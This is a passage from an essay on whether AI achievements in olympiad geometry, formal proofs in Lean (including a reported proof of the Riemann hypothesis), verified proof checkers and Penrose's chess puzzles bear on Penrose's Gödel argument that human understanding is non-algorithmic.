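Tarski's theorem also covers problems that these programs cannot express. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, AlphaGeometry2's language leaves out IMO geometry problems that involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations, or n points where n can be any whole number. Tarski's theorem covers the first three types, including solid geometry because his results extend to any number of dimensions, but not the last.

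The second problem of the 2011 olympiad, usually classed as combinatorics, is a good example. It concerns any finite set of points with no three in a line, and a line that turns about one of them until it hits another, then turns about that one, and so on. Tarski's language could in principle express the problem for seven points, or any other fixed number, but not for all numbers of points at once.

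### What neither success nor failure could show

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm to find out which programs never halt. People do have a knowably sound algorithm that decides every statement of elementary geometry. This is compatible with his conclusion, because elementary geometry can't express the claim that a program never halts. So a program that solved every olympiad geometry problem would not refute the Gödel argument.

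Failure at olympiad geometry would not have supported Penrose's claim either. GPT-4 and later o1 solved none of the test problems by themselves, but an algorithm for the task already existed. Penrose also predicted that long questioning would expose a machine. That can't happen if the questions stay within elementary geometry, because a machine running Tarski's procedure would never give a wrong answer, although it might take longer than the age of the universe to reply.

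Siddharth Bhat, one of Sinha's co-authors, compared IMO geometry to a chess endgame, "fixed with little wiggle room". Computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, but that doesn't establish whether human judgement is computable in general.

### Penrose on geometrical insight

A weaker claim can be tested, that *finding* the right construction takes an act no algorithm can perform. Attributing it to Penrose takes some interpretation, because his main concern was how people see that something is true, not how they find a proof. But his descriptions of insight come close to it. In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose called the ability to "divine (or intuit) truth from falsity" in the right circumstances the hallmark of consciousness, and said there was no clear algorithmic process for it. An interview in Plus reports his view that quantum effects in the brain, the non-algorithmic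 part of thought, are the source of our "capacity for leaps of inspiration". In 1996, he wrote that mathematicians perceive the abstract idea behind a proof, then try to express it in symbols, which matter far less.

His hexagon example includes a leap of this kind. The question is only about numbers of dots, so somebody has to think of the solid cube that makes the answer plain, just as with the midpoint in the isosceles theorem.

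The formula for a single layer of the cube holds for lengths of any size, so Tarski's system can prove it. Adding up the layers from 1 to n, for every whole number n, requires induction, which is outside his system. Penrose could fairly say that olympiad figures, with their fixed number of points, leave out the step from a few pictures to all the whole numbers. But they do include the step of bringing in something the problem never mentions.

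### Constructions without a human source

Programs now take that step routinely. The sixth problem of the 2008 olympiad is a good example, since the organisers usually put the hardest problems third and sixth. In the version Duan and colleagues gave to HAGeo, a circle with centre I touches the four lines containing the sides of a quadrilateral ABCD. The outer common tangents of the incircles of triangles ABD and BCD meet at X. The task is to prove that X lies on the first circle.

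HAGeo added the foot of the perpendicular from I to the line joining B to the centre of the second small circle, and the foot of the perpendicular from B to the line IC. Each new point makes a right angle with B and I, so both lie on the circle with diameter BI. Two of the points where the large circle touches the lines also lie on this circle, for the same reason. The engine could then compare angles around the circle, and it finished the proof.

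HAGeo finds such points with five short rules, each of which detects one kind of coincidence in the drawing. For instance, reflecting the point where a triangle's altitudes meet through the midpoint of a side gives a point on the circle through the three corners. Olympiad contestants learn this as a standard trick, but the program finds it by measuring the drawing. HAGeo chooses among the candidates at random, for up to six rounds, and also tries some constructions that follow none of the rules. The engine then has to prove any pattern found in the drawing.

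The weaker claim is false for problems like these. An algorithm found a construction, so finding one does not require a non-algorithmic act. Wu's method proves many of the same theorems without any construction.

Penrose could reply that a machine can borrow its output from people who understood. That reply would suit a program trained on olympiad solutions, but AlphaGeometry's model learned from random diagrams, and a program worked out which points in each proof were auxiliary. No person chose those points, so the model cannot have copied a person's choice. Nor did anyone store its answers in advance, as someone would have to for Maudlin's table.

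People did write the engine's rules and the list of constructions that the diagram generator uses. Fearnley-Sander made a similar point about an earlier geometry program, Shang-Ching Chou's "China Prover", which used Wu's method. He thought that a certain kind of understanding "is embedded in the algorithm", and he credited it to the people behind the theory, above all David Hilbert. This is fair to Wu's method, because people had proved in advance that it works for a whole class of theorems. But people supplied an understanding of geometry in general, and nobody supplied the idea that solves a particular problem, which is the insight in dispute.

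Chou also learned from running the China Prover that many long-accepted theorems fail in special cases, such as when two points coincide. The program generated these exceptions itself, just as the algebra in the isosceles example produces the condition that B and C are different points. Fearnley-Sander asked whether "man or machine" understood better.

HAGeo involves no training, so the reply about borrowed output can apply only to its five rules. They amount to advice to investigate coincidences in a figure. This advice is human knowledge, but it can be written in a few lines of code.

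### Search in place of insight

Defenders of Penrose can accept all this and say that the programs replace insight with search. *AI at the Olympiad*, published by the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, collects its scientists' 2024 reactions to AlphaGeometry. It reports Thomas Fink's argument that AI lacks an instinct for deep mathematical insight and that "advancing mathematics requires a great deal of intuition". The blog post *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"* describes the "aha" of insight as a sudden reorganisation of a whole problem, categorically different from faster search.

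They are right that the processes look different. AlphaGeometry could test about 262,000 constructions on one problem, while a contestant has four and a half hours for three problems. Sinha and colleagues, who support the algebraic methods, also distinguish similarity to human reasoning from generality of intelligence.

The results on harder problems also give the defenders some support. The table shows the share of the 409 rated problems from Duan and colleagues that each method solved at each difficulty level. Random points and HAGeo each had 2,048 attempts per problem, and AlphaGeometry had a search of roughly comparable size.

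| Human difficulty rating | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73% | 79% | 88% |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39% | 55% | 78% |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18% | 18% | 41% |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Random guessing solved only 14 more problems when given four times as many attempts. Extra speed soon stops helping much, so knowing what to try matters a great deal on hard problems. A defender of Penrose could say that this knowledge comes from human insight.

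However, in the same figures, the problems people find hard are also hard for search. If people found constructions by some faculty unrelated to search, there would be no particular reason for the two kinds of difficulty to agree so well. This is weak evidence, since hard problems also tend to have long proofs, which would slow down any solver. Five simple rules account for most of the gap between random guessing and HAGeo, so at least part of knowing which constructions to try is algorithmic.

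The other defence is that a person may reach the same construction by a different method. This is very likely true, but that method may also be an algorithm. A neural network that proposes a point without any search is running an algorithm, and AlphaGeometry2's model sometimes needed only its first suggestion. Most AI researchers would accept that people think in their own way, but this is no reason to believe that human thinking is non-algorithmic. Anyone who uses this defence also gives up the claim that no algorithm could find what people find.

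### Evidence that would separate the readings

An algorithm exists that gives every right answer in elementary geometry, so we can't tell from people's right answers whether they are running one. Evidence would have to come from how they work. Researchers could record contestants' rough drawings point by point, count the constructions they abandon, and check whether their wrong guesses resemble those of a network trained on the same problems. A close match would suggest that choosing which point to add is an ordinary learned skill.

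Suppose instead that experts often chose the right point at once, on figures unlike any they had seen, while every program needed thousands of attempts. That would show that people have a method the programs lack, but not that the method is non-algorithmic, because somebody might later write it as a program, as happened with the five rules.

A test of whether understanding is computable has to use questions that no single algorithm can settle. Tarski's richer theory, which covers polygons with any number of corners, includes many such questions. Penrose would have the right kind of evidence if people kept settling them while every program failed, even with far more time. Olympiad problems, even those about n points, are a poor test because the organisers have a proof of each one before they set it. If that proof fits within the usual axioms, a program could in principle find it too. Questions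 that nobody has yet answered would make a better test.

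## Do AI proofs of research theorems reach the mathematics that Penrose's argument is about?

The second problem of the 2024 olympiad is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every n from some point on. The only solution is a = b = 1. Tarski's geometry cannot express this problem, because the problem concerns infinitely many whole numbers n. Arithmetic can, and Gödel's theorem applies to arithmetic, so no single algorithm answers every question that arithmetic can express.

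### From the olympiad to research

AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind, solved that problem in July 2024, along with two algebra problems. One of the algebra problems was the hardest in the contest, and only five of the 609 contestants solved it completely. A neural network in AlphaProof proposes steps of a proof in Lean. Lean rejects any step that breaks its rules, and AlphaProof searches for ways to extend the rest, much as a chess program searches through moves. The network had practised on tens of millions of statements that another model had translated into Lean. On the hardest problems, it also practised on variations of the problem itself.

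People translated the contest problems into Lean for AlphaProof. It took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on this work in November 2025, according to a timeline from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. By then general language models had scored 35 at the next olympiad, and in 2026 one scored 42.

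Progress on research problems was slower at first. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, also from November 2025, used one copy of GPT-5 to write proofs and another to criticise them. It reported proofs of nearly a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory, but warned readers not to assume any of them were correct yet, because translating them into Lean was taking longer than expected.

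Less than a year later, in July 2026, Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, saw AI solve major problems, which she had not believed it could do. In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), she wrote that a single prompt was now enough to solve some difficult problems, including some she had tried and failed to solve. In September, Scientific American reported that an internal OpenAI model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict infinite speeds. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), says that about 45 per cent of them came with Lean code. Three papers, all without Lean code, were retracted after OpenAI's mathematicians or their readers found a sign error.

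### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. The zeros of this function govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2.

Claude's first reported attempt to prove the hypothesis failed. Anthropic's staff asked it for a proof in the summer of 2026, and it produced a related theorem instead, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product of the request. The theorem raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

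The successful attempt used different techniques and ran from 6 October to 16 November. The fullest account is Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge traces the argument to a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns equations over finite number systems. A non-zero polynomial of degree D in one variable has at most D zeros, counting a zero of order m as m zeros. For example, x² has a zero of order 2 at 0. If the polynomial has a zero of order m at each of N points, N is at most D/m. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions to his equation by constructing a polynomial with a high-order zero at each one.

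Over the whole numbers, the order of a zero has no obvious counterpart. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate the order of a zero with a long chain of theta lifts. These operations carry highly symmetrical functions from one group of symmetries to another.

The result is a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. It contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. A version in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

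Alpöge and Claude contributed different things to the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge, a number theorist, steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Few people could have given that guidance. The argument also uses much earlier human work. Tao's first impression was that it drew on the full power of the Langlands program, a vast web of theorems and conjectures that links number theory to the study of symmetry. But Alpöge writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so those parts cannot have depended on his own understanding.

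The proof is therefore weaker evidence about what a machine can do alone than the results OpenAI obtained from a single prompt. Torres (2026) takes this contrast from *Quanta Magazine* in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The proof is much stronger evidence about how hard a problem a machine can help to solve. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Forshaw (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the rules predate AI and that the institute has not decided whether to pay.

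### How people checked it

Nobody can read 17 million lines, but the proof can be checked without doing so. Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard listed four things to establish about any Lean proof written by AI: that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement and not a subtly different one, and that it does not exploit a fault in Lean.

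People had already written the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how it was added to Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, well before there was a proof to check against it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Excluding 1 is harmless because the function is infinite there and Mathlib has to assign it an arbitrary value.

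Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, ran the other checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) that every file compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also exported the whole proof to one file of about 62 gigabytes and ran it through checkers that other programmers had written independently of Lean's own. One of them, con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in the file in three and a quarter minutes.

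The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), issued the day after the announcement, reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and that two separate tools had matched its conclusion to Mathlib's statement. It expresses "full confidence" in the proof.

Such checks cover only the Lean code. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof. This mismatch cannot arise for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge published no written proof.

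### A program that adds up divisors

As Riemann stated it, the hypothesis does not look like a claim that some computation never stops. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to one about whole numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of the numbers that divide n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every n from 1 upwards,

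σ(n) ≤ H + exp(H) × ln(H)

where exp(H) is e to the power H and ln is the natural logarithm.

The divisors of n = 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. H is about 3.1032, exp(H) is about 22.269 and ln(H) is about 1.1324, so the right-hand side is about 28.32 and the inequality narrowly holds. The number 12 has many divisors for its size, and a counterexample would need even more relative to its size.

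We can write a program that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. At stage m, it takes each n up to m, adds up the divisors of n, and computes the right-hand side to m decimal places. It halts if the sum exceeds the right-hand side by more than the rounding error. If some n violates the inequality, a late enough stage will use enough decimal places to detect it; otherwise the program runs for ever. Apart from the logarithm and the exponential, the program needs only school arithmetic.

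The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a statement that a particular computation never halts, the kind of statement Penrose's argument relies on. By 2021, computers had confirmed that the first 12 trillion or so zeros lie where Riemann expected, but such checking could never prove that they all do. A machine helped find the proof, which required a different method.

Lean has also checked a proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis about divisors. Lagarias built on a result of Guy Robin, who proved in 1984 that the hypothesis is equivalent to a similar inequality for every n above 5,040. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formal proof of Robin's equivalence, and that the resulting proof of Robin's inequality passed the full comparison test.

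### Proofs and counterexamples

Anyone can refute a false claim that a program never halts by running the program until it stops. If AI succeeded in mathematics mainly by searching for counterexamples, its successes would be in a kind of task that Penrose never doubted machines could do well.

In July 2026 an AI system refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The counterexample is only a few lines long, and Goldberg complains that it "doesn't really teach us anything".

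Other results of 2026 needed more than a search. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, making heavy use of AI, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. According to Tao, their strategy was to build an approximate solution numerically, then turn it into an exact one using rigorous perturbation theory, the study of how small changes affect a solution. The exact solution is a counterexample to the hope that the equations always behave well, but the numerical work alone could not have established it, because an approximate solution that seems to be heading for infinite speed may not have an exact one near it.

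The Riemann hypothesis fits the suspicion even less, because there was no counterexample to find. A few famous cases cannot show how often AI succeeds by proof and how often by refutation. But a single proof that a computation never halts, even one made with a human partner, shows that AI can contribute more than refutations.

### Lean's own Gödel sentence

None of this refutes the Gödel argument, because that argument is about fixed systems of rules and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses only the rules of one such system.

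*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean's rules prove exactly the same statements of arithmetic as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice and an axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual operations of set theory cannot reach them from below. The two systems also agree on second-order arithmetic, which can talk about sets of whole numbers too. The inequality about divisors is therefore a theorem of that set theory, and a program that listed all the theory's proofs would eventually print a proof of it, though certainly not within the lifetime of the universe.

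Penrose's argument allows for this. He claims that for each system people can know to be sound, there is some statement that a particular computation never halts, which people can establish and the system cannot. The argument does not determine which famous conjectures a given system cannot prove, and the Riemann hypothesis has turned out to be provable in Lean.

For Lean, one such statement is its Gödel sentence, the claim that a search through everything Lean's rules can prove never reaches a contradiction. If the rules are consistent, Lean cannot prove this claim, but people who trust the rules will accept it.

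Lean can establish such facts about weaker systems. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, gives a formal proof that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory without the axiom of choice is consistent, using only part of Lean's rules and the principle that every statement is either true or false. Mathematicians had long been able to prove this by assuming stronger axioms. Lean's rules already contain many of the steps that someone starting from ordinary set theory would take by trusting that theory. People built those steps in when they designed Lean, and any AI that works in Lean benefits from that decision.

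The limit became a practical matter in the summer of 2026. On 25 July the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published what looked like a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is a famous open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. The official checker accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of an independent one. The disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's code, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a repair ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

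The fault was in the program, not in the rules it was meant to apply, but the program is an algorithm too. In early July, someone could have had excellent reasons to trust the official checker and conclude that it would never accept a contradiction, and they would have been wrong. This is a practical example of the critics' old point that G(F) is true only if F is consistent.

Penrose could fairly reply that mathematicians trusted the rules, not the code, and repaired the code to match what they understood. The question is then whether the rules can be trusted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that some people worried about how Lean treated one kind of definition, though he thought the worry exaggerated. His confidence was probably justified, but it was a judgement about a complicated system, and other informed people did not fully share it.

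### Can a language model take the step in words?

A language model writing in English is not confined to Lean's rules. If someone asks it whether the search for a contradiction in Lean ever halts, it can answer that the search runs forever, because the rules are sound and sound rules never lead to a contradiction. A mathematician would give the same argument, but it also appears in textbooks on Gödel's theorems and in Penrose's own books, so the model may only be repeating what it has read.

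The making of con-leche, the checker that accepted the Riemann proof in about three minutes, is more informative. After the bugs of that summer, Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it could never accept a false theorem. On 30 July he described to Claude a first design that would have justified each step of a proof in set theory as it went along. This was too slow, so he abandoned it for a checker that could be proved correct once. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent, under Breitner's heavy supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory.

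Lean itself checked that proof, but the proof does not establish Lean's own consistency outright, because it assumes that the set theory used for the interpretation is consistent. Some such assumption was unavoidable. If con-leche accepts whatever Lean's rules allow, then an outright proof in Lean that con-leche never accepts a contradiction would also prove Lean's consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem Lean would then be inconsistent.

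Claude therefore proved that if a certain set theory is consistent, then so is the checker. This was a large and difficult piece of work, and it is the half of the Gödel step that critics have always said a machine could do. The other half is deciding that the set theory deserves trust, which this project assumed, as people had for decades.

A harder test would use formal systems that nobody has discussed before. Researchers could write a few dozen and hide contradictions in half of them, deep enough that a quick search would miss them. They could then ask mathematicians and language models which systems they would trust, and why. Stating the Gödel sentence for each system is mechanical, so the score would depend only on the judgement of consistency. The designers would know that the systems with hidden contradictions were inconsistent, but they would have only the usual reasons for believing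 that the others were consistent.

If people did much better than models on such a test, Penrose's supporters would have their first measured human advantage in the judgement his argument depends on. If models did as well as people, it would be harder to maintain that algorithms cannot make this judgement. His supporters could still maintain it, because a model that did well on a few dozen systems would still be a program with a C_k(k) of its own.

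### Choosing new axioms

An AI result would bear most directly on Penrose's argument if Lean's rules could not settle whether a particular program never halts, and the AI showed that it never does by proposing a new axiom and giving good reasons to believe it. The result would matter much more if the AI could do this repeatedly, with axioms that continued to produce no contradictions.

A test could draw on the work of the logician Harvey Friedman, who has spent decades constructing statements about whole numbers, in fairly ordinary combinatorial terms, that no one can prove without assuming infinite sizes larger than any that Lean's rules provide. It would need a new example, because his are in print with the axioms they need, and a model could look up the answer. Repeatedly adding consistency statements to the axioms would not count for much, since a program can do that by itself and the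 difficulty lies in judging which additions to trust.

Human mathematicians are less reliable at choosing axioms than Penrose's account of insight suggests. Frege's inconsistent axioms are the famous example, but there is a more recent one. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt suggested an axiom asserting that an extremely large infinite size exists. Kenneth Kunen soon proved that it contradicts ordinary set theory with the axiom of choice. Reinhardt was an expert, and the axiom was a natural extension of ones that set theorists still accept. An AI that sometimes chose a bad axiom would not necessarily be worse than human mathematicians, so "reliably" in this test can only mean about as reliably as the best people.

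People also rarely choose new axioms. Mathematicians took decades to accept the axiom of choice, and as Feferman pointed out, most everyday mathematics needs far less than the axioms they already have. Every proof Lean has checked stays within its rules, and so would nearly all the proofs people published over the same period if someone translated them into Lean. Comparing AI with people on ordinary research would therefore seldom test the ability Penrose's argument is about, however many open problems AI solves.

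If an AI proposes an inconsistent axiom, a search will eventually find the contradiction, as Kunen did within a few years. No search can confirm a sound axiom, so mathematicians would have to decide whether to accept it on the same informal grounds they use for each other's proposals. They might also refuse to credit an axiom to a program until they could see the reasons for it.

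## Does producing a correct proof show understanding?

Penrose has long held that a machine can give right answers without understanding them. In the Times Higher Education interview, he described understanding as the quality that tells people "what the computations mean, what they are being done for", and what to make of the answers. He was sure that brains also compute, but thought that understanding requires consciousness. He declines to define "understanding" or "consciousness", and McCarthy, who rejected his conclusions about machines, agreed that definitions would be premature.

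### What Penrose has said since 2025

In TubeGraph's machine-made summary of what appears to be Penrose's interview with the channel This Is World, he objects to the name "artificial intelligence" because he thinks intelligence requires consciousness, and he would rather call what computers have cleverness. He also repeats the core of his Gödel argument, that only someone who understands why rules are true can go beyond them. The interview appeared on 22 February 2025, according to the show notes of *Roger Penrose is WRONG about Gödel's Theorem and AI Consciousness* (2025), a Doom Debates podcast episode that criticises it.

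Penrose also expects AI to surpass people at many tasks, so a machine that proves a hard theorem would not necessarily surprise him. He thinks the greatest danger is the widespread belief that machines are or could become conscious.

Penrose does not seem to have commented publicly on the 2026 AI proofs. The television series *Closer To Truth* was broadcasting six new interviews with him in October 2025 (Kuhn 2025, *Roger Penrose and Me*), before the proofs appeared. FQxI's video *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?* went online on 6 November 2026, but it shows a conversation from a 2024 conference.

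Penrose can easily reply that understanding requires consciousness and computers can't be conscious, so no proof by a computer, however good, could show understanding. For this to be more than a point about the word "understanding", he needs a task on which a lack of understanding affects performance, and he has looked for one in chess.

### A chess position that programs misjudge

In 2017 the Penrose Institute published a chess position that Penrose had composed to defeat computers. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. White has a king and four pawns, and it is White's move.

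A person can work out that White is safe. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are jammed together on one side of the board and can't move. Black's three bishops can move, but only on dark squares. White's four pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can never capture them or check a king that stays on light squares. White can therefore keep moving the king between light squares and leave the pawns where they are. Capturing a rook would let Black's pieces out. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

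Chess programs rated the position as hopeless for White. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that an old program, Fritz 13, put Black 31.72 pawns ahead, and that a stronger one, Houdini, put the lead at 24.91. *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, an article on Chess.com, reports that Stockfish 8 gave a lead of 28 after five minutes. Such programs search many moves ahead and then estimate who is winning, largely by counting material. Their search does not reach the fifty-move draw because it lies too far ahead. ChessBase's editor, Frederic Friedel, removed two of the bishops, which left far fewer positions to search, and Fritz 13 then found the draw in seconds.

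Penrose conceded, in an explanation quoted in Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020), that Fritz and Stockfish "played correctly and achieved a draw", but maintained that they did not understand the position. Some programs set to a low skill level did not accept a draw, lost their bishops one after another and eventually blundered into a losing position.

The example does show that playing good moves is different from understanding why they are good. But it is poor evidence that human understanding is non-algorithmic, because the human reasoning consists of a few simple steps that someone could program. On *Penrose Puzzle*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, one contributor wrote that a routine for detecting trapped pieces would solve the position in a fraction of a second, but would probably make an engine weaker overall. Another got an engine to rate the position as an exact draw after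 stepping it forwards and backwards through the moves. The grandmaster Miguel Illescas, who had worked on IBM's Deep Blue, suggested a more general rule in *On human and computer intelligence in chess* (Friedel, 2017). If several of the best moves have identical ratings that stay the same as the search goes deeper, nobody can win.

Friedel thought a different position made the point better. White is already far behind and can draw only by giving up a bishop, then pushing one pawn after another until they form a wall across the board. Programs of the time chose the wrong plan and lost, whereas in Penrose's example the misjudgement loses the game only for programs set to play badly.

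### Later engines and language models

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues gave a version of it 53 puzzles, made up of Penrose's positions and similar ones, and it solved under 4 per cent. When they started its practice games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96 per cent. When they also varied the counter for the fifty-move rule in practice, it solved all of them.

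The more revealing tests kept the practice positions separate from the test positions. With a random split of the puzzles into practice and test sets, AlphaZero solved 88 per cent of the test set. When it practised on one of Penrose's positions and was tested on the other, its success rate was 12 per cent. A person who had understood why the first position was a draw would probably have done better on the second. Zahavy and colleagues, who include Hassabis, concluded that there is "no fundamental or incomputable problem" here, only the familiar difficulties of exploring enough and generalising to new cases. They are right about computability, since chess is finite and an algorithm could in principle play it perfectly. But their result supports Penrose's observation that a program can play superbly without having the reason a position is won or drawn in a form it can apply to other positions.

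Engines have since built such defences. In a game in April 2025, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's ideas, gave up its queen to reach a position that Stockfish's heavy pieces could not enter. Stockfish had rated its win as all but certain, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), but the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. Stockfish still won the match.

Language models have nearly the opposite profile. They can discuss chess, but at the end of 2025 they played it badly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models, and even OpenAI's o3, on its low-effort setting, reached a rating of only 758 against chess engines, about the level of a beginner. Newer models may do much better. No one seems to have published a test of language models on Penrose's own positions. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) is a broader test, with five categories that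 range from the rules, through tactics and judging positions, to describing in words what is going on. This divides understanding chess into several skills that a player could have separately.

### Proofs that teach mathematicians little

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, who criticize the AI proofs of 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and follow, and must give them insight. They point out that mathematicians value proofs because a proof lets you see for yourself that a theorem is true. Until recently, they add, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true.

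Two recent AI proofs give good grounds for the complaint. Mathematicians in Brumfiel's (2026) radio report, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, said they weren't learning much from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as computer code. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that he was joking when he said a written version would take 250,000 pages. It would take about 60,000, and he suspects that most of them are unnecessary.

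De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing, but their definition is too strict. Under it, Alpöge and Claude would not have proved anything, although anyone with a computer can check the steps. Mathematicians had a similar argument over the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. The geometer William Thurston thought that controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and put it down to a "continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" (quoted in Avigad 2026, *Mathematical Understanding*). On that reading, a proof can establish a theorem and still leave people wanting a better proof.

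A proof that teaches readers little doesn't show that the machine that produced it understood nothing. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood spent years looking for proofs of claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan had reached by an intuition they could not fully reconstruct, but few people would conclude that he understood nothing. A clear proof doesn't show that its author understood it either. A program that printed every possible string of symbols would eventually print Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, one of the clearest in mathematics, without understanding it. How much a proof teaches depends on how the author wrote it and what the readers already know, as well as on the author's understanding.

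A proof that is unreadable now may also have a readable version that nobody has written yet. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that a proof is easier to understand when it is short relative to a shared library of known concepts. A machine could try to shorten its own proof by finding repeated patterns and naming them. If this reduced the 17 million lines to a few hundred pages, the complaint about human understanding would be much weaker. Letovsky also calls the complaint moving the goalposts, since critics deny that an achievement was real intelligence as soon as a program manages it. That is unfair to Penrose, who said long before these results that right answers were not enough to show understanding.

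### Understanding as a set of abilities

Avigad, a logician who works on computer proofs, thinks a theory of mathematical understanding should describe abilities to think and reason, regardless of whether a student, an expert or a neural network has them.

One of his examples is the theorem that if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 1² + 2² and 13 = 2² + 3², and 5 × 13 = 65 = 4² + 7². One proof simply multiplies out the brackets in

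(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

It is correct, but it does not show where the right-hand side came from. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b². A short calculation shows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Any sum of two squares is a norm, so the product of two such sums is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares.

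Someone who understands the second proof can also adapt it. Replacing i with a square root of −2 changes the norm to a² + 2b², and the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of this form also has this form, as in 3 × 11 = 33 = 5² + 2 × 2². An examiner can test whether a person or a program can make that change and say which steps still hold.

McCarthy had sketched in 1995 how a program might acquire abilities of this kind. He imagined a robot that represents its beliefs as sentences in a logical language. Part of its memory serves as its consciousness, in that the robot can reason only with sentences held there. The robot also observes how it came to its beliefs, keeps a journal of past ones, and can answer questions such as "Why don't I believe P?". McCarthy thought this fitted Penrose's description of awareness and understanding, though Penrose would say it leaves out the experience.

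The computer scientist Moore, in *Puzzles reveal the limits of AI*, likewise holds that only people have the "Aha!" moment when confusion turns into clarity. His example is the magic square, which arranges the numbers 1 to 9 so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A program can try all 362,880 arrangements and find the eight that work. Moore instead starts from the hint that these eight are all rotations or reflections of one another, so they all have the same middle number. Replacing every number x by 10 − x turns one magic square into another, so the middle number must be 5, the only number equal to 10 minus itself.

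Moore's contrast is convincing for a program that only tries arrangements, but a program could also follow the symmetry argument, which can be written down step by step. On the ability account, understanding depends on whether the solver can use the idea again, for instance on a square made from the numbers 2 to 10, where the same reasoning puts 6 in the middle. Moore could answer that a solver that did this would still have had no moment of clarity, but he and Penrose would then be talking about an experience that the puzzle cannot test.

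### What models can do besides prove

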